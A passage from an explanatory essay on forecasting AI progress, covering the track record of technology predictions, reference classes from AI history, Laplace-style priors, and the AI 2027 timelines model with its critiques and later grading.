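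Karnofsky also had a stake in the answer, since he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history and critics had replied that nobody can foresee such things. Luu chose his better forecasters from memory, which he admits could bias the comparison. They include technologists with deep knowledge of their field and the economist Bryan Caplan, who got everything right mostly by betting against other people's bold claims. Neither Karnofsky's sample nor Luu's suggests that futurists are too timid, and both men found that Kurzweil's main fault was expecting too much too soon.

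### Trends in cost

Cost forecasts are easier to score because costs are recorded as numbers. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied 53 technologies whose costs tended to fall exponentially, each at its own rate. They modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. It falls by a fixed amount each year, plus or minus a random amount, and the next year's change starts from the new level. They tested the model by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at a past date and comparing it with what followed.

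A forecast from such a model can go wrong because of future surprises or because the forecaster measured the past slope badly. In the simplest version, where surprises in different years are independent, the variance of the error is

*K*<sup>2</sup>(*τ* + *τ*<sup>2</sup>/*m*).

Here *K* is the typical size of one year's surprise, *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the slope. The first term comes from future surprises and the second from error in the estimated slope, whose effect grows with every year the forecaster extends the line. The table shows the factor by which a forecast would typically miss (one standard deviation) if *K* were 10 per cent.

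| Years ahead | Slope from 5 years of data | Slope from 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.88 |

When a forecast reaches further ahead than its data reach back, error in the estimated slope adds more variance than future surprises do. If someone extends a two-year AI trend by five years, the slope error adds two and a half times as much variance as the surprises. Using a longer window of past data helps only if the underlying rate has stayed the same, and people dispute whether it has for METR's time horizons.

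Instead of extrapolating costs over time, forecasters can use Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. An earlier comparison, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), found that Wright's law forecast slightly better than assuming a steady fall over time. But according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two methods usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. Forecasters therefore shouldn't treat agreement between them as independent confirmation.

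In a 2021 paper, Jing Meng and colleagues compared such models' forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies with forecasts that experts had given in earlier surveys. The models' ranges were much more likely to contain the actual cost, and their central estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. Yet both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. These scored forecasts erred in the direction that the stories about Newcomb would suggest, but the models did so without considering technical limitations.

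In the 2022 forecasting tournament, by contrast, participants were too optimistic about younger green technologies. They overestimated direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air by a factor of at least 30. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both climate technology and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about their own fields.

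### Which error is more common

These records don't support the claim that technology forecasters in general trust present limitations too much. When someone named an invention and a date decades away, the usual mistake was to expect it too soon or to expect something that never came. Part of that pattern comes from how researchers collect forecasts, since lists of predicted inventions leave out the ones nobody predicted. But the evidence least affected by this problem, from Wise and from Fye and colleagues, shows roughly balanced errors.

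The evidence for underestimation is strongest where progress was already under way, as with electronics after 1966 and energy costs before 2019. Much of AI is similar because it is an information technology with measured trends, and reviews of old forecasts repeatedly found that information technologies were the easiest to predict. Forecasters should therefore be slow to assume that a limitation will last if scores on the task are already rising. They have less reason to be optimistic about abilities without such a trend, or about machines that must work in the physical world. The evidence on robots is mixed. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about autonomous and robotic technologies were more accurate than most, while Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about physical systems were less accurate.

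A 40 to 50 per cent chance is a reasonable starting estimate for a bold, specific claim about a technology 20 or 30 years away, since Kahn and Wiener, Asimov and Clarke were all right at about that rate. This figure is rough and applies only to claims that a thoughtful person has already picked out as likely. Claims about a technology's effects on society deserve less confidence, because Wise found that Americans predicted the effects of inventions significantly less accurately than the inventions themselves. For example, a forecaster could correctly predict the year in which an AI agent can plan a wedding but badly misjudge how many couples will use one.

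## Choosing a reference class from the history of AI

Other technologies give a forecaster a rough starting estimate, but 70 years of predictions about AI seem a closer match. Some promised advances that did not arrive when predicted, and others said AI could not do things it later did. A forecaster will distrust every early date if they study only the first kind, or every late date if they study only the second.

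### The inside view and the outside view

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described two ways to make a forecast. A forecaster who takes the inside view thinks about the case itself, including the plan, the obstacles and the remaining steps. One who takes the outside view sets those details aside and asks how similar cases turned out.

Kahneman, a psychologist, knew the difference from experience. In the 1970s he joined a team in Israel writing a school course on judgement and decision-making. About a year in, each member wrote down an estimate of the time remaining, and these ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. His own written estimate had been as short as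 everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

The similar teams are the reference class in this story, and the base rate for finishing is about 60 per cent. The method worked because nobody disputed which teams were similar, whereas in AI people disagree about which cases to compare. Armstrong and colleagues found that both sides of the field's first big argument took the outside view, reasoning from real cases. The founders of AI had often built working machines from simple models of complicated problems, so they expected to do the same with intelligence. Dreyfus saw early success followed by disappointment in the AI projects of the following decade, and expected more disappointment.

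Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing such a pattern by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. They apply this test to Hanson's model, which treats farming and industry as steps in a series of revolutions and projects the date of the next one. If Europe had lacked coal, industry might have come much later, and the model would give a different date for AI even though nothing about AI had changed. The record of broken promises has a similar weakness. If the field's founders had been more cautious, the record would be better, but AI would have been just as hard to build. So although the record is good evidence about how far to trust a researcher's confident date, it is poor evidence about when AI will arrive.

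### Promises of early success

The founders of AI set out their plans in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Ten people would spend two months working from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They would try to find ways to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Read literally, the proposal forecasts only a "significant advance" on one or more of these problems, which is a more modest claim than its reputation suggests. Armstrong and colleagues still call it wildly inaccurate, because every task proved much harder than the organisers implied.

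They also think a careful reader in 1955 should have found it convincing. The organisers included the founder of information theory, Claude Shannon, and the designer of IBM's first mass-produced computer, and they had divided the problem into parts. Computers could already do calculations that otherwise required highly skilled people, and nobody had reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be harder.

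Herbert Simon, another pioneer, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years for a computer to beat the champion in a match. But Muehlhauser (2016) looked up famous AI forecasts in their original context and found that people often exaggerate the optimism of the period. Simon's best-known line, from 1960, is that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He added that people would keep their greatest advantage in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service, so it isn't clear that he was predicting human-level AI.

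Marvin Minsky's most quoted forecast is even less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported him as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor as ready to explore the Moon for months. Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was too optimistic.

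A 1972 survey is better evidence, because nobody picked the respondents for their quotable opinions. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27 per cent expected this within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent later than that. The typical respondent was therefore more cautious than the famous pioneers. Even so, the median answer fell between 1992 and 2022, which was too early.

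### The database of AI predictions

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found 257 AI predictions published from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and colleagues analysed the dates and found no sign that they were converging. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years overall, 26 for experts and 27 for non-experts, and nothing else in the data distinguished the two groups. More than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and the predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern as those still open.

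The lack of an expert advantage fits what psychologists know about expertise. People make good judgements when they repeat a task often and quickly find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years makes that prediction once and has to wait 20 years to find out whether it was right.

The database also has gaps. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from a collection assembled for the same institute and found that about 70 per cent came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The search found only three forecasts published between 1971 and 1992. Researchers had by then learned to avoid giving dates, and the database includes only forecasts with dates. Muehlhauser also thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs called expert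 systems. If so, the claim that AI researchers have repeatedly promised human-level AI rests largely on one period, from 1956 to 1973.

Forecasters can't learn how close human-level AI is from the fact that every predicted date that has passed was wrong. Human-level AI will arrive once, if at all, and any predicted date that passes before then must be wrong. Even on the day before it arrives, the record of expired predictions will contain only failures.

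The same problem explains why 22 of the 23 failed predictions in Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* were too early. The list includes only predictions whose deadline passed unmet, and a prediction that something will happen by a deadline can fail only by being too early. The list also leaves out every prediction that came true and includes only one prediction per person. Some of its outcomes rest on weak sources, so it is useful mainly for finding predictions worth checking.

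### Driverless cars

Driverless cars make a better test, because the promises had near dates and the technology has partly arrived. The roboticist Rodney Brooks reproduces 20 predictions by industry executives, which he had collected by 2017, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. He chose both the predictions and the standard for judging them, but most would be years too early even by a generous standard.

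Driverless taxis have since become an ordinary service in some places. Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. By December 2026 it was providing more than 500,000 a week in 15 markets, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, though the cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

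The cars also seem to be safer than human drivers where they operate. Waymo reports 271 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and estimates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million earlier miles, found 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, although Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers.

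The service still falls short of what the executives promised. When a Waymo car's software has low confidence about what to do, it sends a request for help to a person at a remote centre. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, and so many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind and stationary taxis blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open. It took its cars off all American freeways in November 2026 after several traffic incidents, according to Fox 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*. As of January 2026, no company claimed to have a car that could drive itself anywhere in any weather.

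The history of driverless cars therefore supplies evidence for both sides, so a forecaster can't settle the question by citing it alone. The executives of 2017 expected the technology too soon, while Levy and Murnane were too pessimistic about left turns in 2004.

### Claims that AI could not do something

The table lists some well-known denials. The last column gives the number of years until AI did the task or came close enough to make the claim doubtful.

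| Claim | Stated reason | Outcome | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, 1960: no program could tell that "pen" means a playpen in "The box was in the pen" | The program would need an encyclopedia's worth of facts about the world | Language models of the early 2020s can handle such sentences | About 60 |
| Dreyfus, 1965: computers could not cope with ambiguity and context | People rely on background awareness that rules don't capture | True of rule-based programs, but neural networks made rapid progress | About 55 |
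| US advisory committee, 1966: no machine translation of general scientific text was in "immediate prospect" | Machine output still needed heavy human editing | Correct | None |
| Douglas Hofstadter, 1979: no program that only plays chess would beat everyone | The best chess would require general intelligence | Deep Blue, a chess machine, beat the world champion in 1997 | 18 |
| Levy and Murnane, 2004: it was hard to imagine anyone finding the rules for a left turn across traffic | The driver processes too much information to write down as rules | Google announced self-driving cars in 2010, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020 | 6 or 16 |
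| Hector Levesque and colleagues, 2012: a program would have to think to solve Winograd schemas | The answers depend on common sense, and word statistics don't reveal them | A language model scored about 90 per cent in 2019 | 7 |
| Brooks, 2017: no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first course | Research was stuck on reasoning and common sense | Language models were writing and explaining code by 2023 | About 6 |

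Several of these critics described the methods of their day correctly and then assumed that the task required those methods. Bar-Hillel was right that a translator needs a vast number of facts, but he didn't foresee that a program could learn them from text without anyone entering them by hand. Levy and Murnane made the same mistake about driving.

The outcomes also depend on what each person claimed. The 1966 committee limited itself to the near future and was right. Brooks's (2017) remark about code was a fair description of the programs then available and would mislead only someone who took it as a forecast. The Winograd schemas raise a different difficulty, since many researchers concluded from the high scores that the test had never required thought.

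The waits in the table shrink from about 60 years to six or seven, but this doesn't establish that limitations now fall faster, because the table includes only refuted claims. A claim from 2012 can appear in 2026 only if AI refuted it within 14 years, so any recent claim that will hold for another half-century is missing. An undated claim that AI will never do something can fail or stay open, but it can never be confirmed, so the failure rate among settled claims will always be 100 per cent. Predicted dates for human-level AI have the opposite problem, since every settled case is a promise that failed.

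### What Dreyfus got right

Dreyfus's paper for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), is the most instructive denial because it was right about so much for so long. He reviewed work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In each field, he found that a program had succeeded on simple cases, its makers had announced that much more would follow, and progress had then stalled.

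He blamed the programs' method, which was to work through lists of possibilities according to explicit rules. A good chess player, he argued, first senses that one part of the board matters and only then calculates moves there. Similarly, a listener uses the situation to understand an ambiguous word without considering its other meanings. A program that has to examine every possibility will run out of time when the situation is open-ended, and adding rules about which possibilities to ignore creates the same problem again.

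Muehlhauser expected the paper to be poor but judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues call its predictions "astoundingly prescient". For decades, rule-based programs failed to handle ambiguity and context, and the systems that eventually did so learn from examples. Shannon had made a related suggestion in 1961, that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer in which no single part had a describable job and large groups of parts performed each function together. This is a fair description of a neural network. He warned that designing such a machine might take "very penetrating insights".

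Dreyfus was less accurate about chess. He wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 a program called MacHack beat him. He protested that he had only been describing the programs of 1965. Deep Blue's victory over the world champion in 1997 did more damage to his theory, because it won largely by examining vast numbers of positions, the approach he had said would fail. Faster hardware was enough for chess, which has fixed rules and a small board, but not for conversation.

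In his 1965 paper, Dreyfus wrote as if his argument applied to digital computers in general, but Muehlhauser notes that elsewhere in the paper Dreyfus makes clear that he means computers programmed with the methods of the time. His claim held up very well for those methods, but it failed for digital computers in general, because neural networks run on them too. Even if forecasters in 1965 had accepted the narrower claim, they couldn't have used it to work out whether better methods would take five years or 50.

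By the usual signs of credibility, the Dartmouth organisers should have been more reliable than a philosopher with no experience of computing. But his argument had two strengths that someone could have checked at the time. He named a specific thing the programs lacked, and he showed that results had stopped improving in several separate fields. A critic who cites him as a precedent today needs evidence of both. Many can still name something that language models lack, but few can point to several fields in which scores have stalled.

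### Brooks's dated predictions

Most denials have no date, so it is hard to tell how often they turn out to be right. Brooks's are an exception. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of predictions about cars, robots and space travel, and he has graded them every year since. For most, he named a year before which the event would not happen. In January 2026 he concluded that the predictions had held up well and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought he was a pessimist.

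Brooks has done best on machines that work in the physical world. He predicted that no laboratory robot would be able to navigate almost any American home before 2026, and he had seen none when that year began. He also predicted that nobody would deploy a robot that helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, he graded that prediction and six others early because he saw no chance that they would turn out wrong. Nineteen predictions remain open.

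His hardest case is a driverless taxi service that takes passengers between points of their choice in a major city, which he did not expect before 2032. By the start of 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He didn't count his prediction as failed, because people still help the cars remotely. That is defensible, since in 2018 he meant cars that needed no such help. But his date was badly wrong as an estimate of when passengers could take a taxi with nobody at the wheel.

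Language models also surprised him. He had correctly predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and grow out of published work, but he says he had no idea what it would be.

A prediction that something won't happen before a given year stays correct if the event comes a century later or never. Anyone who gave the year 2100 for every item on the list would have a nearly perfect record so far. Brooks's scores therefore show that few things arrived sooner than he expected, but not that he judged their timing well. Electric cars are an example, by his own account. He said they would not reach 30 per cent of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was still below 8.5 per cent. The prediction was safe, but 2027 would have been much too optimistic as an estimate of the date.

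### A probability based only on past failure

A forecaster who trusts neither the promises nor the denials can start from the bare fact that people have tried to build human-level AI since 1956 and have not succeeded. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and suppose that before the first trial every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of *n* failures in a row is then 1/(*n* + 1). After *n* failures, the probability of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

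*P* = 1 − (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

With 70 years of failure and ten years to come, this gives 1 − 71/81, or about 12 per cent.

The rule has an absurd consequence. Before any failures, it gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and 91 per cent in the first ten. Nobody should have believed in 1956 that human-level AI was almost certain by 1966. In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson replaced the 50 per cent with a smaller first-year chance, *f*. The formula becomes

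*P* = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1/*f* − 1),

which is Laplace's rule when *f* is one half. To choose *f*, he looked at how often people had succeeded at comparable things, such as developing an ambitious technology that a whole scientific field was pursuing or proving a well-known mathematical conjecture. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 in the middle.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance in the first ten years | Chance in the next ten, after 70 years of failure |
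|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.9% |

Davidson's other main change was to add versions that count trials by research effort and computation instead of years. A year in which thousands of people work on AI with huge computers offers more chances of success than a year in which a few dozen work with small ones. In a simplified calculation with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, if the next ten years contain as much research as the past 70, they count as 70 trials, and the probability of success in that decade rises from 2.6 to 16 per cent. Combining the versions, Davidson arrived at about 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100.

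A forecaster who chooses when to start counting is also choosing a reference class. For the AI-planned wedding, counting from 1956 gives a 1 in 72 chance under Laplace's rule that it will happen in the next year. Counting only the two years or so in which agents have been able to use a web browser gives 1 in 4. Laplace's rule doesn't determine which start date to use, but the forecaster can justify the later one because nobody was seriously attempting the task before then.

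None of these versions takes account of how well AI works. They would give the same answer if programs had not improved since the 1960s, or for a time machine if a field of the same size had spent 70 years trying to build one. In versions that count in years, each further year without AGI lowers the probability a little, even if AI wins gold medals in mathematics that year. Davidson left such evidence out on purpose, so that people could see what the history of failure alone implies and then adjust for the rest. A figure of 1 to 12 per cent for the next decade is a reasonable starting point, but forecasters should adjust it for the evidence these versions leave out.

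### Matching the class to the question

The 95 dated predictions are the right comparison for a confident date for human-level AI. Based on them, one person's date, even an expert's, seems to be a weak clue that could be off by decades in either direction. They are not a reason to add 20 years to the date, since an expired prediction shows only that human-level AI has not arrived yet.

When someone claims that AI can never do a task, the table of denials is more relevant. It gives a forecaster reason to doubt the claim, but the waits in the table range from six years to about 60, so she needs another way to estimate when AI might do the task.

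For a product launch, a forecaster should use the narrowest reference class that contains enough cases. A forecast based on the 20 executives' predictions would have given Waymo a low chance of keeping its promise to add five American cities to its existing five in 2026. But Waymo had opened both of the cities it promised for 2025, so Brooks expected it to succeed. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that it was open to the public in 14 cities by September. For a household robot, the failed promises about cars and Brooks's record on robots are the better guide, because no company yet sells one that can cope with ordinary homes.

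If scores on a task are already rising, a forecaster should give these classes little weight. Simon's optimism in 1957 and Bar-Hillel's pessimism in 1960 are almost no help in predicting next year's result on a benchmark that researchers have measured for three years. Past predictions are most useful for abilities that nobody can yet measure, but people also disagree most about which past predictions are comparable for these abilities. A forecaster can limit her bias by writing down which cases belong in the class before she counts how they turned out. If two classes seem equally reasonable and give estimates of 5 and 40 per cent, she should report both, because the disagreement is part of her uncertainty.

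## Turning a list of missing abilities into a date

When there is no trend to extend and the reference classes disagree, a forecaster can list the gaps between current systems and the milestone, estimate how long each will take to close, and combine the estimates. Other people can then dispute the list item by item, which is harder to do with a bare date. But the resulting date depends heavily on how closely the gaps are linked and whether the list is complete, and the forecaster will seldom know either.

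### The arithmetic of several gaps

Suppose an agent needs four more abilities to plan a wedding. It must remember agreements for months, judge which vendors are reliable, bargain, and repair its own mistakes. A forecaster gives each ability a 70 per cent chance of arriving within five years. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them arrive is 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 24 per cent. If a single advance would supply all four, the chance is 70 per cent.

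Most real cases lie between the two, because the same money, chips and research contribute to every ability. Suppose the next five years are equally likely to be fast, with a 95 per cent chance of closing each gap, or slow, with a 45 per cent chance. Each gap still has a 70 per cent chance overall, but the chance of closing all four is now (0.95<sup>4</sup> + 0.45<sup>4</sup>)/2, or 43 per cent. The table also shows the effect of adding a fifth gap that she had overlooked.

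| How the gaps are linked | Chance of closing four | Chance of closing five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24% | 17% |
| All affected by the same fast or slow period | 43% | 40% |
| All close together | 70% | 70% |

Multiplying the chances as if the gaps were independent therefore gives too low a figure when the gaps are linked, and the error grows with the length of the list. If she split "judging vendors" into three narrower abilities and gave each 70 per cent, the product would fall from 24 to 12 per cent, even though the technology had not changed. The product is also too low if developers can work around some of the gaps. If each gap has a one in five chance of not mattering, the chance of getting past each one rises to 76 per cent and the product to 33 per cent.

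Estimating a waiting time takes a different calculation. Suppose each gap takes three years to close on average, independently of the others, and is equally likely to close at any moment while it remains open. The average wait until the last of the four closes is

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 6.25 years.

With four gaps open, the first closes after nine months on average, the second a year later, the third 18 months after that, and the last after another three years, for a total of 6.25 years. A fifth gap adds about seven months if researchers work on it from the start, which brings the total to 6.85 years. If they can't start until the other four have closed, it adds three years, and the total is 9.25. A forecast that leaves out a gap can be too early by about seven months or by three years, depending on whether anyone was already working on that gap.

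### The list behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates programming and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. To support those dates, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that does the coding work of the company's best engineer 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system for every human research engineer, using 5 per cent of its computing budget.

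Their more detailed method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, the set of open-ended machine learning problems. They used five of its seven tasks and defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best person could achieve with eight hours per task. They then listed what such a system would still lack. The table gives each forecaster's median for the size of each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. FutureSearch is a forecasting company, and its column combines the estimates of two professional forecasters.

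| Gap | What the AI must learn to handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Tasks that take a person about a month, at 80% success | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Files totalling more than 500,000 lines of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
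| Specialisation | The actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything missing from the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the gaps close in order and the model adds them up. The later gaps are small because they cover only what remains to be learned. For example, Lifland gives parallel projects just 1.4 months because he thinks an AI that can manage a huge codebase will already have most of the skills they require. The simulation also correlates the gaps, so when one takes a long time, the others tend to as well.

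Adding the medians understates the total, because the ranges extend much further above the medians than below them. Lifland's 80 per cent range for feedback loops runs from 0.8 to 45 months. With the type of distribution he used, the median is six months but the average is about 21.

The model then converts months of progress at the 2024 pace into calendar time. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast. He and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to compute, so overall progress would by then run at 4.75 times the 2024 pace. The speedup begins well before that point, and with Lifland's medians it roughly halves the wait for a superhuman coder.

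Some of the inputs are little more than guesses. For engineering complexity, Lifland treated the larger codebases as equivalent to a fourfold increase in task length, or two doublings at three months each. He cut the resulting six months to three because the tasks would not be getting harder in any other way, then multiplied and divided that estimate by six to get a range. For feedback loops, he had an AI model, o3-mini, combine three rough ranges.

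The list still helps locate disagreements. FutureSearch's total is 32 months longer than Lifland's, and feedback loops account for the largest part of the difference. FutureSearch noted that AI agents had checked their RE-Bench scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times, so an agent might struggle when nobody supplies a score. Lifland expected skills learned on long, clearly scored tasks to carry over to vaguer ones, though he admitted that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly been less useful in practice than he expected. An experiment that removed the scores could help settle this, but forecasts that give only a date offer no such specific claim to test.

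Those were the medians that Lifland and FutureSearch got from the model in April 2025, while Jurkovic got 2027. All three moved their overall forecasts later to account for factors the model left out: Lifland to 2030, Jurkovic to 2028 and FutureSearch to 2033. FutureSearch's forecasters explain in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

### titotal's criticism and the reply

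In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast, including its use of RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which put saturation in 2026. But the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates instead, and Lifland's range ran to January 2031, so the curve made the result look more closely tied to data than it was. titotal also objected that the gaps describe a technology nobody has built, so there is no good way to check their sizes.

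The most technical objection concerned time horizons, which make up the largest gap in Lifland's list. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that each doubling of the horizon would take 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting length, whether that is 15 nanoseconds of work or 15 minutes. titotal added that many other curves fit the few available measurements equally well, and drew six of them. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

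In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data but defended the accelerating one. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth must eventually outpace any exponential. They also said that anyone who assumes a much shorter starting horizon should assume a longer first doubling. This answers the nanosecond example but gives no reason for choosing 10 per cent over 5 or 15.

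titotal had also run the model backwards and found that it implied AI had slowed research down in earlier years. The cause was a programming mistake. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code had AI speeding up algorithmic progress 3.06 times, when Lifland had intended 1.87. Correcting this moved the median of the simpler version of the model, which only extends time horizons, by nine months. All the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted, along with a few of the forecasters' own, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent. Lifland had already revised the benchmarks-and-gaps version in May 2025, from December 2028 to March 2030, mainly because research yields diminishing returns.

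titotal and the forecasters disagreed most about what such a model is for. titotal thinks nobody should base life decisions on a model without strong theory or evidence behind it. The forecasters replied that someone choosing whether to spend three years at law school has to assume something about AI, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Their reply is reasonable as long as readers know how much of the model is intuition. When a model's median moves by more than two years after a few months of outside checking, forecasters should give a wide range around it.

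### What the later model changed

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the list with a single required time horizon, the task length at which its forecasters think AI could replace a company's whole coding staff. Forecasters now account for missing abilities by adjusting that horizon. If real projects are messier than METR's tasks, for example, they require a longer one. This leaves fewer numbers to guess but makes it harder to see which missing ability is responsible for the delay.

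With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old time-horizon model did on its accelerating curve. Smaller benefits from AI's help with research account for about two of those years. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and updated estimates of time horizons and other inputs each add one year. The old forecast was early mainly because it was too optimistic about how fast the known gaps in AI's abilities would close, and none of the five years comes from a newly discovered gap.

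Lifland still adds time for what the model may have missed. He had moved the old model's median from December 2028 to 2030 for this reason, and later thought 2030 looked more accurate. With the new model, he moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because developers might run short of training data.

His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo is less impressed by lists of limitations, and describes the past decade as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". He takes two limitations seriously, the lack of continual learning and the large amount of data that AI needs to learn a skill. But he doubts that developers must solve either before AI can automate AI research, because frequent updates and large files of notes might be enough. If he is right, neither belongs on the list for that milestone, though both might belong on a list for AGI.

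### Grading the scenario

The AI 2027 scenario made enough dated predictions for people to check its pace. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The individual results varied widely. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 per cent to 85 by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. Because some of the benchmark's tests are faulty, a model that hadn't seen the answers probably couldn't have scored 85. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. METR's 80 per cent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario's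 dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of a mistaken curve that the forecasters had published.

The result also depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned compute, so the project averaged within each category before combining the categories. Averaging the predictions directly gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent.

At 65 per cent of the scenario's speed, the events it placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project expects growth in compute and staff to slow, which moves the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace higher, at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. At that pace, the same calculation from April 2025, without the adjustment for slowing growth, would have the events start between March and October 2027 and end between spring 2028 and spring 2029. The update's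 forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so any deliberate slowdown would make the dates later.

The scenario was faster than most of the forecasters expected, so a pace of 65 per cent doesn't mean that they were too optimistic by a third. The scenario had the superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that speed, the coder would arrive in March 2028, still earlier than Lifland's overall median of 2030.

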